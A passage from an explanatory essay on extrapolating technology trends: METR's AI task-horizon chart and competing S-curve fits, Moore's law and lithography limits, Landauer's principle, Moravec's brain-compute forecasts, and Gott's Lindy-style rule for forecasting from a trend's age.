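Growth since 2023 seems faster than over the whole period. METR's 95% range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which excludes the whole-period figure of 196 days. But the range doesn't account for someone choosing the start date after looking at the chart, a danger Jurvetson warned about with computing power. A start date is easier to defend if something happened then that could have changed the slope. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, suggests that this was the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The post about METR's revision accepts the faster rate but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the computing that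 developers can afford.

METR faced the same choice in a November 2026 report on Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Dividing the data at a different date could give a different ratio.

### A plateau fitted to the same models

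*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a single logistic S-curve to the horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where it is halfway to its ceiling, falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before publication. METR had measured a horizon of 94 minutes for a leading model released shortly before that date and 109 minutes for one released shortly after, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and four hours.

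METR had also tried an S-curve in the appendix to its original paper, and placed the inflection point far in the future. It now rejects this kind of fit because the estimated ceiling is so unstable.

The scale used to measure error may account for much of the disagreement. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes, so missing GPT-4's five-minute horizon by a factor of two adds about 25 to the total, while missing a 170-minute horizon by 10% adds about 290. The eight models released from September 2024 onwards therefore almost entirely determine the curve's shape. Over those 14 months, the horizons in minutes rose in a nearly straight line, like the middle of an S-curve.

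Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason for a plateau. They split a model's horizon into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability a model gets from its size, its data and its ordinary training. "Reasoning" is the quality of its step-by-step reasoning, which is zero for models that lack it. The numbers γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part counts. If both parts follow S-curves, the inflection points estimated from the data are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early growth until they became too expensive, and reasoning then kept total ability rising. Without another breakthrough of similar size, total ability would soon level off.

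They compared five fits by mean squared error. The square root, in the last column, is easier to interpret.

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two parts, each an S-curve | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two parts, each a flexible curve (spline) | 512 | 23 |
| Two parts, each exponential | 2,875 | 54 |

The errors in the table can't be used to rank the shapes of growth, even though they appear to support S-curves strongly. If γ₂ is close to zero, the two-part exponential becomes a single exponential. The best two-part exponential should therefore do at least as well as METR's line on any one measure of error, yet its error here is eight times as large. This is possible because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success on individual tasks, METR fitted its line to logarithms, and only the single S-curve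 was fitted to minimize the errors in minutes that the table reports. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also calculated every error on the data used for fitting, because 15 models were too few for an out-of-sample test. Their two-part model has six adjustable quantities for its growth curves, while METR's line has two.

The paper also contains a theorem about the product of k technologies' S-curves when their inflection points are evenly spaced in time. Before the first inflection point, all k curves grow exponentially, and the product grows k times as fast as any one of them. Each technology nearly stops contributing once it passes its inflection point. With three technologies, the growth rate is about 3 times the early rate of a single technology, then 2 times, then 1, and then close to zero. Progress can therefore look exponential for a long time and still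 stop after the last technology has matured.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't account for the most striking feature of METR's chart, the faster growth in horizons from 2024. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying S-curves means adding them, and each one bends downwards, so the growth rate of their product can only fall. The fitted model can speed up because its formula includes a "1 +" that the theorem leaves out. This term lets reasoning contribute nothing at first and then a great deal. The theorem shows that a plateau can follow apparently exponential growth, but it gives no reason to expect one at a particular date.

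Ge and colleagues presented their work as showing that exponential forecasts are fragile. They wrote that they were not trying to establish a rigorous forecast of their own, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. In their abstract, they made the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth even in the shorter term, but their data fit exponential growth and a plateau about equally well.

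### What later AI models scored

There was already evidence against the single S-curve before the paper appeared. In December 2025, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks. That was above the fitted ceiling, although the 95% range, from 110 to 1,268 minutes, also included much lower values.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein, who said that "extremely noisy" was meant literally. The new tasks had raised some models' estimates, including GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the S-curve's ceiling by 55% would put it at no more than six hours, which is half the estimate for Opus 4.6 but still within its range.

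In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as ones it completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. For the strongest models, METR had data on only one side of the curve relating success to task length. It could therefore say with some confidence that these models had passed the ceiling of three to four hours, but not by how much.

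Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gave Ge and colleagues first place in a mock hall of fame for misidentified S-curves. Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually ends, but objects to assuming that it will end just when someone is analysing it. He suggests using the age of a poorly understood trend to estimate how much longer it will last. He treats Ge and colleagues' fitted curve as a firm prediction. They include caveats that it is not one, but their abstract is bold enough to make his reading partly fair.

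His criticism applies less well to the two-part model. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so no measurement from that spring could have favoured either. A later test came with METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added much longer tasks and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

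A rough calculation suggests that this is too high for the two-part model. Extending METR's seven-month trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes gives about six and a half hours in early July 2026. By then the reasoning part would be about halfway to its ceiling and the base part would be close to its own, so the plateau should be near 13 hours, about a third of a working week.

We can use the same news to test METR's three slopes. Extending each slope from Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon in late November 2025 to Astra's release on 3 September 2026 gives the following horizons.

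| Slope since | Doubling time | Horizon expected for September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 14 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 24 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 49 hours |

If a working week is 40 hours, the steepest slope gave the closest forecast, and the original seven-month exponential trend that made the chart famous was too low by a factor of nearly three. The plateau was also too low. One news report about one group of models on a changed set of tasks is weak evidence for choosing between 89 days and 110, but it is enough to reject a ceiling of a few hours.

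Growth in this measure may still be weak evidence about other kinds of work. According to Newsroom America, METR also asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on OpenAI's internal use of AI to argue that the length of real research tasks completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Four months at one company is a short record, and 80% success is a stricter standard than 50%. But the essay raises the possibility that one ability keeps growing exponentially on tasks a program can check while growth in another is already slowing.

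### Equal ratios and equal progress

Calling the growth exponential assumes that each doubling of the horizon is a similar amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. In simplified form, their equation is

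ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t)

Here α is the ability of an AI system, and f converts the time a task takes a person into its difficulty for AI. METR assumes that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of f, requiring only that longer tasks are never easier than shorter ones.

The result was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Raising a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. To check that the bend was not just a better fit to the same data, Nguyen and Fithian predicted success on groups of tasks they had left out of the fitting.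 Their versions scored better than a straight line on all 12 measures, mostly because they made better predictions for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

The faster growth since 2024 appears in the models' abilities as well as their horizons, so the paper doesn't support the idea that it is an illusion produced as models passed quickly through the flat region. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities and rescaled them to fit METR's chart, they almost coincided with METR's horizon estimates, with an R-squared of 0.996. METR's straight-line assumption had made its estimates behave more like measurements of ability than like true horizons. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend.

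Their finding matters more beyond the longest tasks, which take a person about 30 hours. Nobody knows the shape of f there. If difficulty rises steeply with length, the horizon could level off even while ability keeps improving at the same rate. If difficulty hardly rises, because a month of programming consists of much the same steps as a week, the horizon could rise sharply after a small gain in ability. An S-curve fitted to horizons could therefore show a plateau that reflects the tasks METR chose rather than the AI systems.

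### Solar panels and the airspeed record

People often expect a plateau too early. Another of Alexander's examples is a chart by the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra that compares the growth of solar power with successive projections from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. The projections repeatedly showed the solar capacity installed each year staying roughly level or even falling. Instead it kept rising, from roughly 17 gigawatts in 2010 to around 600 in 2024, doubling about every 2.7 years.

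If yearly additions stay level, the total rises in a straight line, as an S-curve does at its inflection point. So each edition placed the inflection point at about its own publication date, much as the single S-curve did for AI. The agency can partly defend this because it describes its projections as scenarios that follow from stated policies, not forecasts. But governments kept adopting new policies and panels kept getting cheaper, so a scenario that left out further change was biased towards a plateau.

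Alexander also cites a trend that did plateau, the world airspeed record for aircraft that take off under their own power.

| Year | Aircraft | Record in km/h | Growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Gloster Meteor | 976 | |
| 1955 | F-100C Super Sabre | 1,323 | 36% |
| 1965 | YF-12A | 3,332 | 152% |
| 1976 | SR-71 Blackbird | 3,530 | 6% |

The SR-71 still holds the record fifty years later. Jets had replaced propellers when propellers neared their limit, but nothing replaced the jets of the 1960s. Alexander attributes this to engineering limits and an unwillingness to pay for the next technology. The unwillingness to pay probably mattered more, because the X-15, the rocket plane in Edgerton's example, flew about twice as fast as the SR-71 in 1967. It didn't qualify for the record because it was launched from a bomber. Missiles and satellites could by then do much of what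 air forces had wanted very fast aircraft for, and airlines found that few passengers would pay for supersonic flight.

Fitting an S-curve to the airspeed record in 1965 would not have revealed the coming plateau. Growth on an S-curve slows gradually before the ceiling, but the record had just had its fastest decade of growth. The three-point formula gives no ceiling above the records of 1945, 1955 and 1965, because the percentage growth was still increasing. A forecaster who assumed the same percentage growth as in the previous ten years would have expected about 8,400 km/h by 1975.

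## What would make a stage or a level the endpoint

The airspeed record stopped rising mainly because nobody wanted to pay for faster aircraft, although physics allowed them. Other trends end for other reasons, and the evidence needed to show that a trend has an endpoint depends on why it would end.

| Reason for an endpoint | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The scale has a logical maximum | Every home has electricity | The scale is full, and it measures what people care about |
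| Physics sets a limit | A chip gives off some heat whenever it erases data | A law of nature, and sound assumptions about how it applies to the product |
| Money or demand runs out | Supersonic airliners | The cost of the next step, and what buyers would pay for it |
| The trend reaches a target that changes the question | Computers as powerful as a brain | A reason to think that reaching the target would cause the change |

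### A full scale can hide another one

Thompson's endpoint, computing that is available everywhere and all the time, is a logical maximum, as is electricity in every home. About a third of American homes had electricity in 1920, and nearly all did by 1960, so that trend was over. But the average home's electricity use has grown from roughly 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year in 1960 to more than 10,000 now. Much of the increase came from air conditioning, clothes dryers and other machines that few homes had in 1960. No one could have predicted this growth from the share of homes with electricity, because that share had already stopped changing.

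Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, described a destination for computing that sounds much like Thompson's. *The Computer for the 21st Century* (Weiser, 1991) begins, "The most profound technologies are those that disappear." His model was writing, which is on everything from street signs to sweet wrappers and which people read without thinking of it as a technology. He called the equivalent for computers ubiquitous computing. According to a summary by Matuschak, rooms would contain hundreds of computers, from pocket-sized "tabs" to wall-sized "boards". People would pick up the notebook-sized "pads" wherever they found them, like scrap paper, and Weiser considered a pad a failure if it had to be carried from place to place.

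So Weiser did not mean computers that people could take to "the beach, jungle or airport", because even a very powerful laptop with a worldwide network connection kept its user's attention on a single box. He compared having such a laptop to owning just one very important book, which would give little idea of what widespread literacy can do.

A smartphone completes Thompson's path, but it falls short by Weiser's standard because it still demands the user's attention. Weiser's vision has come true mainly in places like cars, where dozens of processors work without the driver noticing. His scale also has an end, since a computer can't demand less than no attention. But he expected much more to follow once computers were everywhere, as it did with writing, whereas Thompson expected mostly small improvements. Both scales are reasonable, but computing could reach the end of one while it was still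 near the start of the other.

### Forty years of predictions about optical lithography

Physical limits seem firmer because nobody chooses the laws of physics. Yet people have predicted the end of Moore's law for decades, often by citing a physical limit on optical lithography, the process that prints circuits on silicon. A machine shines light through a patterned mask, and lenses or mirrors focus the image on a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The smallest feature it can print is

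k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k₁ depends on the chemical and on how well the manufacturer controls the process.

In 1977 industry experts used this formula to predict that optical lithography could not print features much smaller than 1.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (Henderson, 1994) explains why the prediction failed. The experts expected X-rays or electron beams to replace optical lithography, and IBM alone spent over a billion dollars on X-ray lithography. But machines using ordinary ultraviolet light kept improving, and by about 2010 they could print features of about 0.04 microns (40 nanometres) in a single exposure.

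| Quantity | Assumed in 1977 | Machines of about 2010 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength | 240 nanometres | 193 nanometres | 1.2-fold |
| Numerical aperture | 0.167 | 1.35 | 8.1-fold |
| k₁ | 1.0 | About 0.28 | 3.6-fold |
| Smallest feature | 1,440 nanometres | About 40 nanometres | 36-fold |

The formula was correct throughout, but the experts put the wrong numbers into it. They thought shortening the wavelength was the only practical way to make progress, but it contributed the least.

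Their value for the numerical aperture shows how a habit can be mistaken for a law of nature. A larger aperture, meaning a wider cone of light, prints finer features but stays in focus over a shorter distance, equal to 0.5 × wavelength / (numerical aperture)². In 1977, chip makers wanted this distance to be three times the size of the smallest feature. With k₁ at 1, that limits the aperture to 0.5/3, or 0.167. Chip makers later learned to focus precisely enough to accept a ratio of one to one, which allowed an aperture of 0.5. Meanwhile, Nikon and Canon had learned to make much larger lenses. Later machines put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised the aperture above 1.

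People kept predicting the technology's end, with new numbers for its limit. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* cites another announcement, in 1986, that the technology was dead. When Henderson wrote in 1994, experts put the limit at about 0.2 microns and expected to reach it within three or four years. A magazine column from about 1997, *limits of computing*, put it at about 0.1. The eventual successor, extreme ultraviolet light, has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, close to that of X-rays. Manufacturers had planned to use it from 2004 but began large-scale production with it in about 2019, and they still print many layers of each chip with the older light.

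These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the next announced date, but they don't show that Moore's law has no end. Most of them concerned one step in manufacturing, printing the circuit. Even perfect printing cannot make a smaller transistor work well, and parts of Moore's law did end for that reason.

### Speed, density and cost ended separately

By 1995 Moore was joking that "Moore's law" had come to mean almost anything in the semiconductor industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The three most important of these trends have developed differently.

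One is the improvement in speed and power use that came with shrinking transistors, known as Dennard scaling after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard. In each generation, engineers reduced a transistor's dimensions and voltage to about 70% of their previous values. Switching energy is proportional to capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it fell to 0.7 × 0.7², or 34%, of its previous value. The transistor could also switch 1.4 times as fast, so with both changes it used about half as much power. Twice as many transistors fitted into the same area, so the whole chip ran 40% faster without using more power.

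This broke down in the early 2000s. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, by the lithography expert Chris Mack, transistors had become so small that electrons leaked through them even when they were switched off. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage, because they needed it to keep the transistors fully off. At a fixed voltage, another generation of smaller, faster transistors would have doubled the heat from a chip of the same size. Intel's fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and about 6 gigahertz twenty years later. Ten more generations of Dennard scaling would have brought them to about 110 gigahertz.

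The number of transistors per square millimetre kept growing after that, though more slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began large-scale production with its N2 process in late 2025, about two years after the N3E process it improves on. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips* reports that N2 increases density by 15% for a typical mixture of circuits and by up to 20% for logic alone. At that pace, density would double every eight to ten years. The next full step, A14, should raise logic density by another 23% (Ohara 2026, *TSMCも次世代「CFET」の全貌を披露*) and is due to enter volume production in 2028 (Chen 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*), which is about the same pace.

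Cost per transistor may already have stopped falling. In 2015 Mack estimated that the cost of a given area of finished silicon had been rising by about 10% a year while the area of a transistor shrank by 25%, so each transistor still became about 17% cheaper every year. He thought people might look back on 2015 as the year when this reversed. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites a report that an N2 wafer would cost $30,000, about 66% more than its predecessor, and an analysis that found no fall in cost per transistor for over a decade. Rough estimates on the website Live in the Future show the cost falling until 2022 and then rising by 22% with N2. The two accounts disagree about the past ten years, and neither relies on prices published by TSMC. But in both, transistors become more expensive with N2, because the wafer costs at least 50%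 more and holds only about 20% more transistors.

| Measure | Typical change per generation before 2000 | N2 compared with N3E |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and power | 40% faster, with half the power per transistor | 10–15% faster, or 25–30% less power |
| Density | Doubled | 15–20% higher |
| Cost per transistor | Fell steeply | Probably 20–45% higher |

People who argue about whether Moore's law is dead often mean different rows of this table. Wikipedia's *Moore's law* notes that in September 2022 the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, considered it dead, while the head of Intel, Pat Gelsinger, did not. Both could have been right, because Huang was explaining why graphics cards had become more expensive, while Gelsinger was promising a trillion transistors in one package by 2030.

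Even within one row, an announced end can be premature. The SRAM memory cells built into processors hardly shrank in the generation before N2, and many engineers concluded that they would never shrink again. N2 made them considerably smaller, according to Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*.

The names of the processes don't help in finding the limit, because they stopped describing any actual length long ago. Neighbouring transistor gates in a "3 nm" process are 48 nanometres apart, and in an industry forecast from 2022 that distance shrinks only to 38 nanometres by 2037. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the Belgian research centre imec has a plan that runs to a "0.3 nm" process in 2038. A silicon atom is about 0.2 nanometres across, but the name "0.3 nm" doesn't mean that transistors will be close to the size of an atom.

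### The least energy a computation can use

Landauer's principle is a much deeper limit than any in lithography, because it follows from thermodynamics and applies to every material. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cooling the chip doesn't help overall. At a hundredth of room temperature the chip releases a hundredth of the heat, but even a perfect refrigerator then uses enough energy to cancel the saving.

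Current chips are far from this limit. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the energy for switching one logic gate at 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules, or 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's minimum. Sending a bit across a chip takes about 200 million times the minimum.

Chips of the present kind can't close most of that gap. A transistor that held its state with only the minimum energy would constantly flip by accident, so reliable operation needs 10 to 100 times more. Charging and discharging the wires also takes energy. Taking both into account, Ho and colleagues estimated that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI processor of 2023, give or take a factor of five. Efficiency has recently doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, the improvement would run out in about 2044, or between 2037 and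 2050 given the uncertainty in the estimate.

The date depends on the rate of progress as much as on the limit. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) predicted that the trend would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years, but it assumed that efficiency would keep doubling every 1.57 years, as it had on average since 1946. With a doubling time of 2.7 years, the range becomes 26 to 103 years.

Landauer's principle is also conditional, since it applies only when a computer discards information. An ordinary AND gate does this because it outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't show which pair went in. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run every step backwards, and physicists know of no minimum energy for such a machine. Ho and colleagues excluded reversible designs because they would require rebuilding chips from the start. Excluding them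 is sensible for the next decade or two, but it rests on an assumption about engineering, like the one about lenses in 1977.

### Running out of money or customers

Long before chips approach Landauer's limit, the next improvement may cost more than it is worth. Techzine's *TSMC* (2026) reports that the newest extreme ultraviolet machines cost about $400 million each, twice as much as the previous kind, and that TSMC chose not to use them for the processes it plans to introduce in 2028 and 2029. Physics would have allowed finer features, but TSMC expects larger gains from putting more chips into one package, which adds transistors to a product without making each one cheaper. It aims to combine ten large processor chips by 2028, whereas Nvidia's 2026 product has two.

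Judging whether a trend is ending requires comparing the cost of each unit of improvement with what buyers will pay for it. A high price alone is not enough evidence. Lithography machines cost 100 times as much in 2015 as they had 35 years earlier, but they also processed wafers 100 times as fast, so the cost per wafer had not risen.

Demand can also return after it seems to have run out. IEEE Spectrum noted in 2015 that manufacturers could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip, but that few products came close. Seven years later, Nvidia put 80 billion on the H100 and could not make enough of the chips to meet demand. In January 2026, *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026) described the largest boom the industry had ever seen, but said that improvements in density, power and cost had "slowed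 to a crawl". Record sales are therefore poor evidence that the technology still has room to improve.

### Moravec's forecast of a computer equal to the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, chose a different kind of endpoint, the point at which computers match the brain's computing power. He thought machines with human abilities would then become possible, and after this the number of calculations per dollar would no longer be the interesting question. He did not expect computers to stop improving at that point.

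To estimate the brain's power, Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement, and programmers had written software that did roughly the same job. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, calculated that a computer would need a billion operations a second to match the retina. He then scaled this up to the whole brain by the number of nerve cells, which gave 10 trillion operations a second. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, scaled by size instead and multiplied the retina's figure by 100,000.

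| Date of estimate | Operations per second for a whole brain | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | In a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | In a $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* forecast hardware very well. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) mentions a supercomputer that Virginia Tech had built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, which ran at over 10 trillion operations a second. By 2020, a $499 graphics card could do 20 trillion, leaving about $500 for the rest of a $1,000 personal computer, ten years earlier than he had forecast.

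Machines with human abilities did not arrive with either computer. Chatbots that can discuss almost any subject came almost twenty years after the Virginia Tech machine, and people still dispute whether the best AI models match human abilities overall. The trend in computing power held, but that did not make Moravec's interpretation of its endpoint correct.

One explanation, which Moravec offered, is that robotics researchers could not use the supercomputers. This can account for a delay in 2004, but not in 2020, when anyone could buy the graphics card. A better explanation is that he estimated only the computing power needed to run a program as good as the brain, and nobody had that program. He could calculate the retina's figure because programmers already knew how to detect edges. They had no similar programs for reasoning or common sense that he could measure.

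Finding the program can take far more computing than running it. A brain that does 10 trillion operations a second performs about 6 × 10²¹ in its first twenty years. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³, or fifty times as many, to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was well short of human ability. Training also needed a vast collection of text, most of which did not exist in digital form in 1988. Moravec wrote in a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that intelligence needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as computing power. But he expected robots to gather much of that knowledge by seeing and moving. In 1991 he listed neural networks and massive parallelism, both of which today's AI models rely on, among the fads that had bogged down on real problems.

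Moravec expected human-level AI to arrive some time after the hardware was ready. In 1991 he set out four generations of robots, one per decade, with human-like reasoning in the 2030s, so his reasoning could be checked early. The robots of 2000 to 2010 were to have a billion operations a second, about the brain power of a reptile, and would clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook gourmet meals. Computers of that speed were cheap by 2000, but in 2010 the only robot in many homes was a vacuum cleaner that navigated largely by bumping into furniture. By 2004 Moravec had lowered his comparison for a billion operations a second from a reptile's brain to a guppy's.

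## Extrapolating a trend whose cause is unknown

Moravec could give a reason for his forecast, since he thought robots needed faster computers and could show that computers were getting faster. Forecasters often see that a curve has risen for years but disagree about why, and they still have to decide how much longer to expect it to rise. One well-known rule estimates this from the trend's age alone.

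### A forecast from age alone

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), but he first thought of it in 1969, on a visit to the Berlin Wall. Gott recalls in *A grim reckoning* (1997) that the wall was eight years old and that he knew little about East-West relations. He saw no reason to think he had come at a special moment in the wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the middle half of it. The wall's remaining life would be three times its age at the start of that half and a third of its age at the end. He told a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

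Suppose a trend is T years old when someone looks at it, and that this moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in its life. The trend ends within another Y years only if more than a fraction T/(T + Y) of its life has already passed. The chance of this is 1 − T/(T + Y), or

Y / (T + Y)

When Y equals T the chance is 50%, so the trend is as likely as not to last as long again.

Scott Alexander uses the same rule, under the name Lindy's Law, in two essays of May 2026. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) traces the name to the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who took it from an anecdote about Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where people speculated about how long comedians' careers would last. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recommends the rule as the default for a trend that nobody understands. He dates the start of AI's current period of growth to 2019, seven years earlier, and puts the chance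 that it ends within two years at 22%, which matches the formula's result of 2/(7 + 2).

His other essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, addresses people who think human-level AI needs a breakthrough as large as the transformer. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so he gives another breakthrough of that size a 25% chance of arriving within three years, which is 3/(9 + 3). He dates deep learning to 2010, so he gives a breakthrough that large a 25% chance of arriving within about five years.

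These figures are right only if the median time left equals the trend's age. Alexander calculates with the median, although he introduces the rule by saying that a process will continue "on average" for as long as it already has. Ord points out that the median and the average time left cannot both equal the age. If the average equals the age, a trend of age T has a (T/(T + Y))² chance of surviving another Y years, so a seven-year-old trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years. The average time left is infinite if the median equals the age. Alexander also applies the rule to any change in a trend's shape, so his 22% includes the chance that AI progress speeds up.

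Ord explains how the rule can work even for things that don't get sturdier with age. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, and every value from zero up to some maximum seems equally likely at first. Each year that the trend survives is evidence against the high values. After enough years, the estimated time left approaches the trend's age, even though its actual chance of ending each year has not changed. Laplace's rule of succession, which gave Kurzweil's next handover a 5/6 chance, relies on the same reasoning.

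The effect disappears if the chance of ending rises exponentially, as the risk of death does in later life. Some technological trends may follow this pattern. If each step costs twice as much as the last, the risk of running out of money may grow so quickly that a long record gives little reason to expect the trend to continue.

### Dogs, presidents and start dates

The physicist Carlton Caves has argued against the rule since 1999. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) shows that the assumption of observing something at a random moment in its life works when its age is unknown. Once observers know the age, the forecast depends on what they already believed about how long such things last. In a large group of dogs, about half will be in the first half of their lives, but it doesn't follow that a twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24.

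Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by people in his department. Six were over ten years old, and Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule, the six bets would have earned Gott $3,000 on average. Gott told Physics World that the bet was biased against his theory, and added, "I don't do bets." By 2008 all six dogs had died.

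Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, answers that the oldest dogs in a group are special by definition, and that the rule's 95% range should be right for about 95% of the whole group. He reports a success rate of 94.55% for the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the day his 1993 paper came out. This is good evidence that the rule works across a mixed sample, but someone forecasting a single trend knows its age and usually something about its kind, as in Caves's example of the dogs.

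The 95% range is also very wide, from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times that age. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days, so the rule predicted between 3 and 4,953 more. Gott used the constitutional limit of two terms and the records of earlier presidents to narrow the range to 226 to 2,796 more days. Clinton served 2,795 more. Gott accepts that such data can give better predictions than his rule, and recommends the rule for cases where no such data exist. Caves would use it only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale. Computing has many relevant time scales, such as the time it takes to build a chip factory and the number of years for which companies can keep raising their spending.

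The rule also applies only if the observer arrives at a random moment. Gott would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see it begin. Trends have the opposite problem, because people notice them only after they have gone on for a while. If nobody plots a trend until it has four years of data, a seven-year-old trend has been visible for only three years. The observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's visible life, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(3 + 2), or 40%.

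A bigger difficulty is choosing the start date. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* treats defining the thing being dated as a detail that makes a loose claim precise. For computing, the forecast depends largely on that definition. The table shows the forecast the rule gives in 2026 for each of three reasonable dates for the last large shift.

| Last large shift | Years since | Chance of another within 3 years | Chance of another within 10 years | Even chance by |
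|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, 2007 | 19 | 14% | 34% | 2045 |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 53% | 2035 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 71% | 2030 |

Alexander's own list of landmarks also includes 2024, when AI models began to reason step by step, and starting the trend there would raise the three-year chance to 60%. He also calls 2019, the usual date for the start of AI's rapid growth, "sort of" arbitrary, so anyone who wants a particular answer can choose a milestone that gives it.

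In January 2020, 13 years after the last shift, the iPhone, the rule would have given a 3/(13 + 3), or 19%, chance of another shift within three years. ChatGPT arrived just inside that period. The rule would not have predicted this with confidence, but the dates alone gave no reason to think the series was over.

Alexander uses the rule to shift the burden of proof to people who expect AI to stop short of some alarming level. He thinks they should either explain what will stop it or accept Lindy's Law. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, from the same year, similarly calls a bet on a break in the trend "hardly a conservative position". But the rule supports continuation less than this suggests. If a seven-year-old trend needs another seven years to reach that level, the rule gives it only an even chance of getting there.

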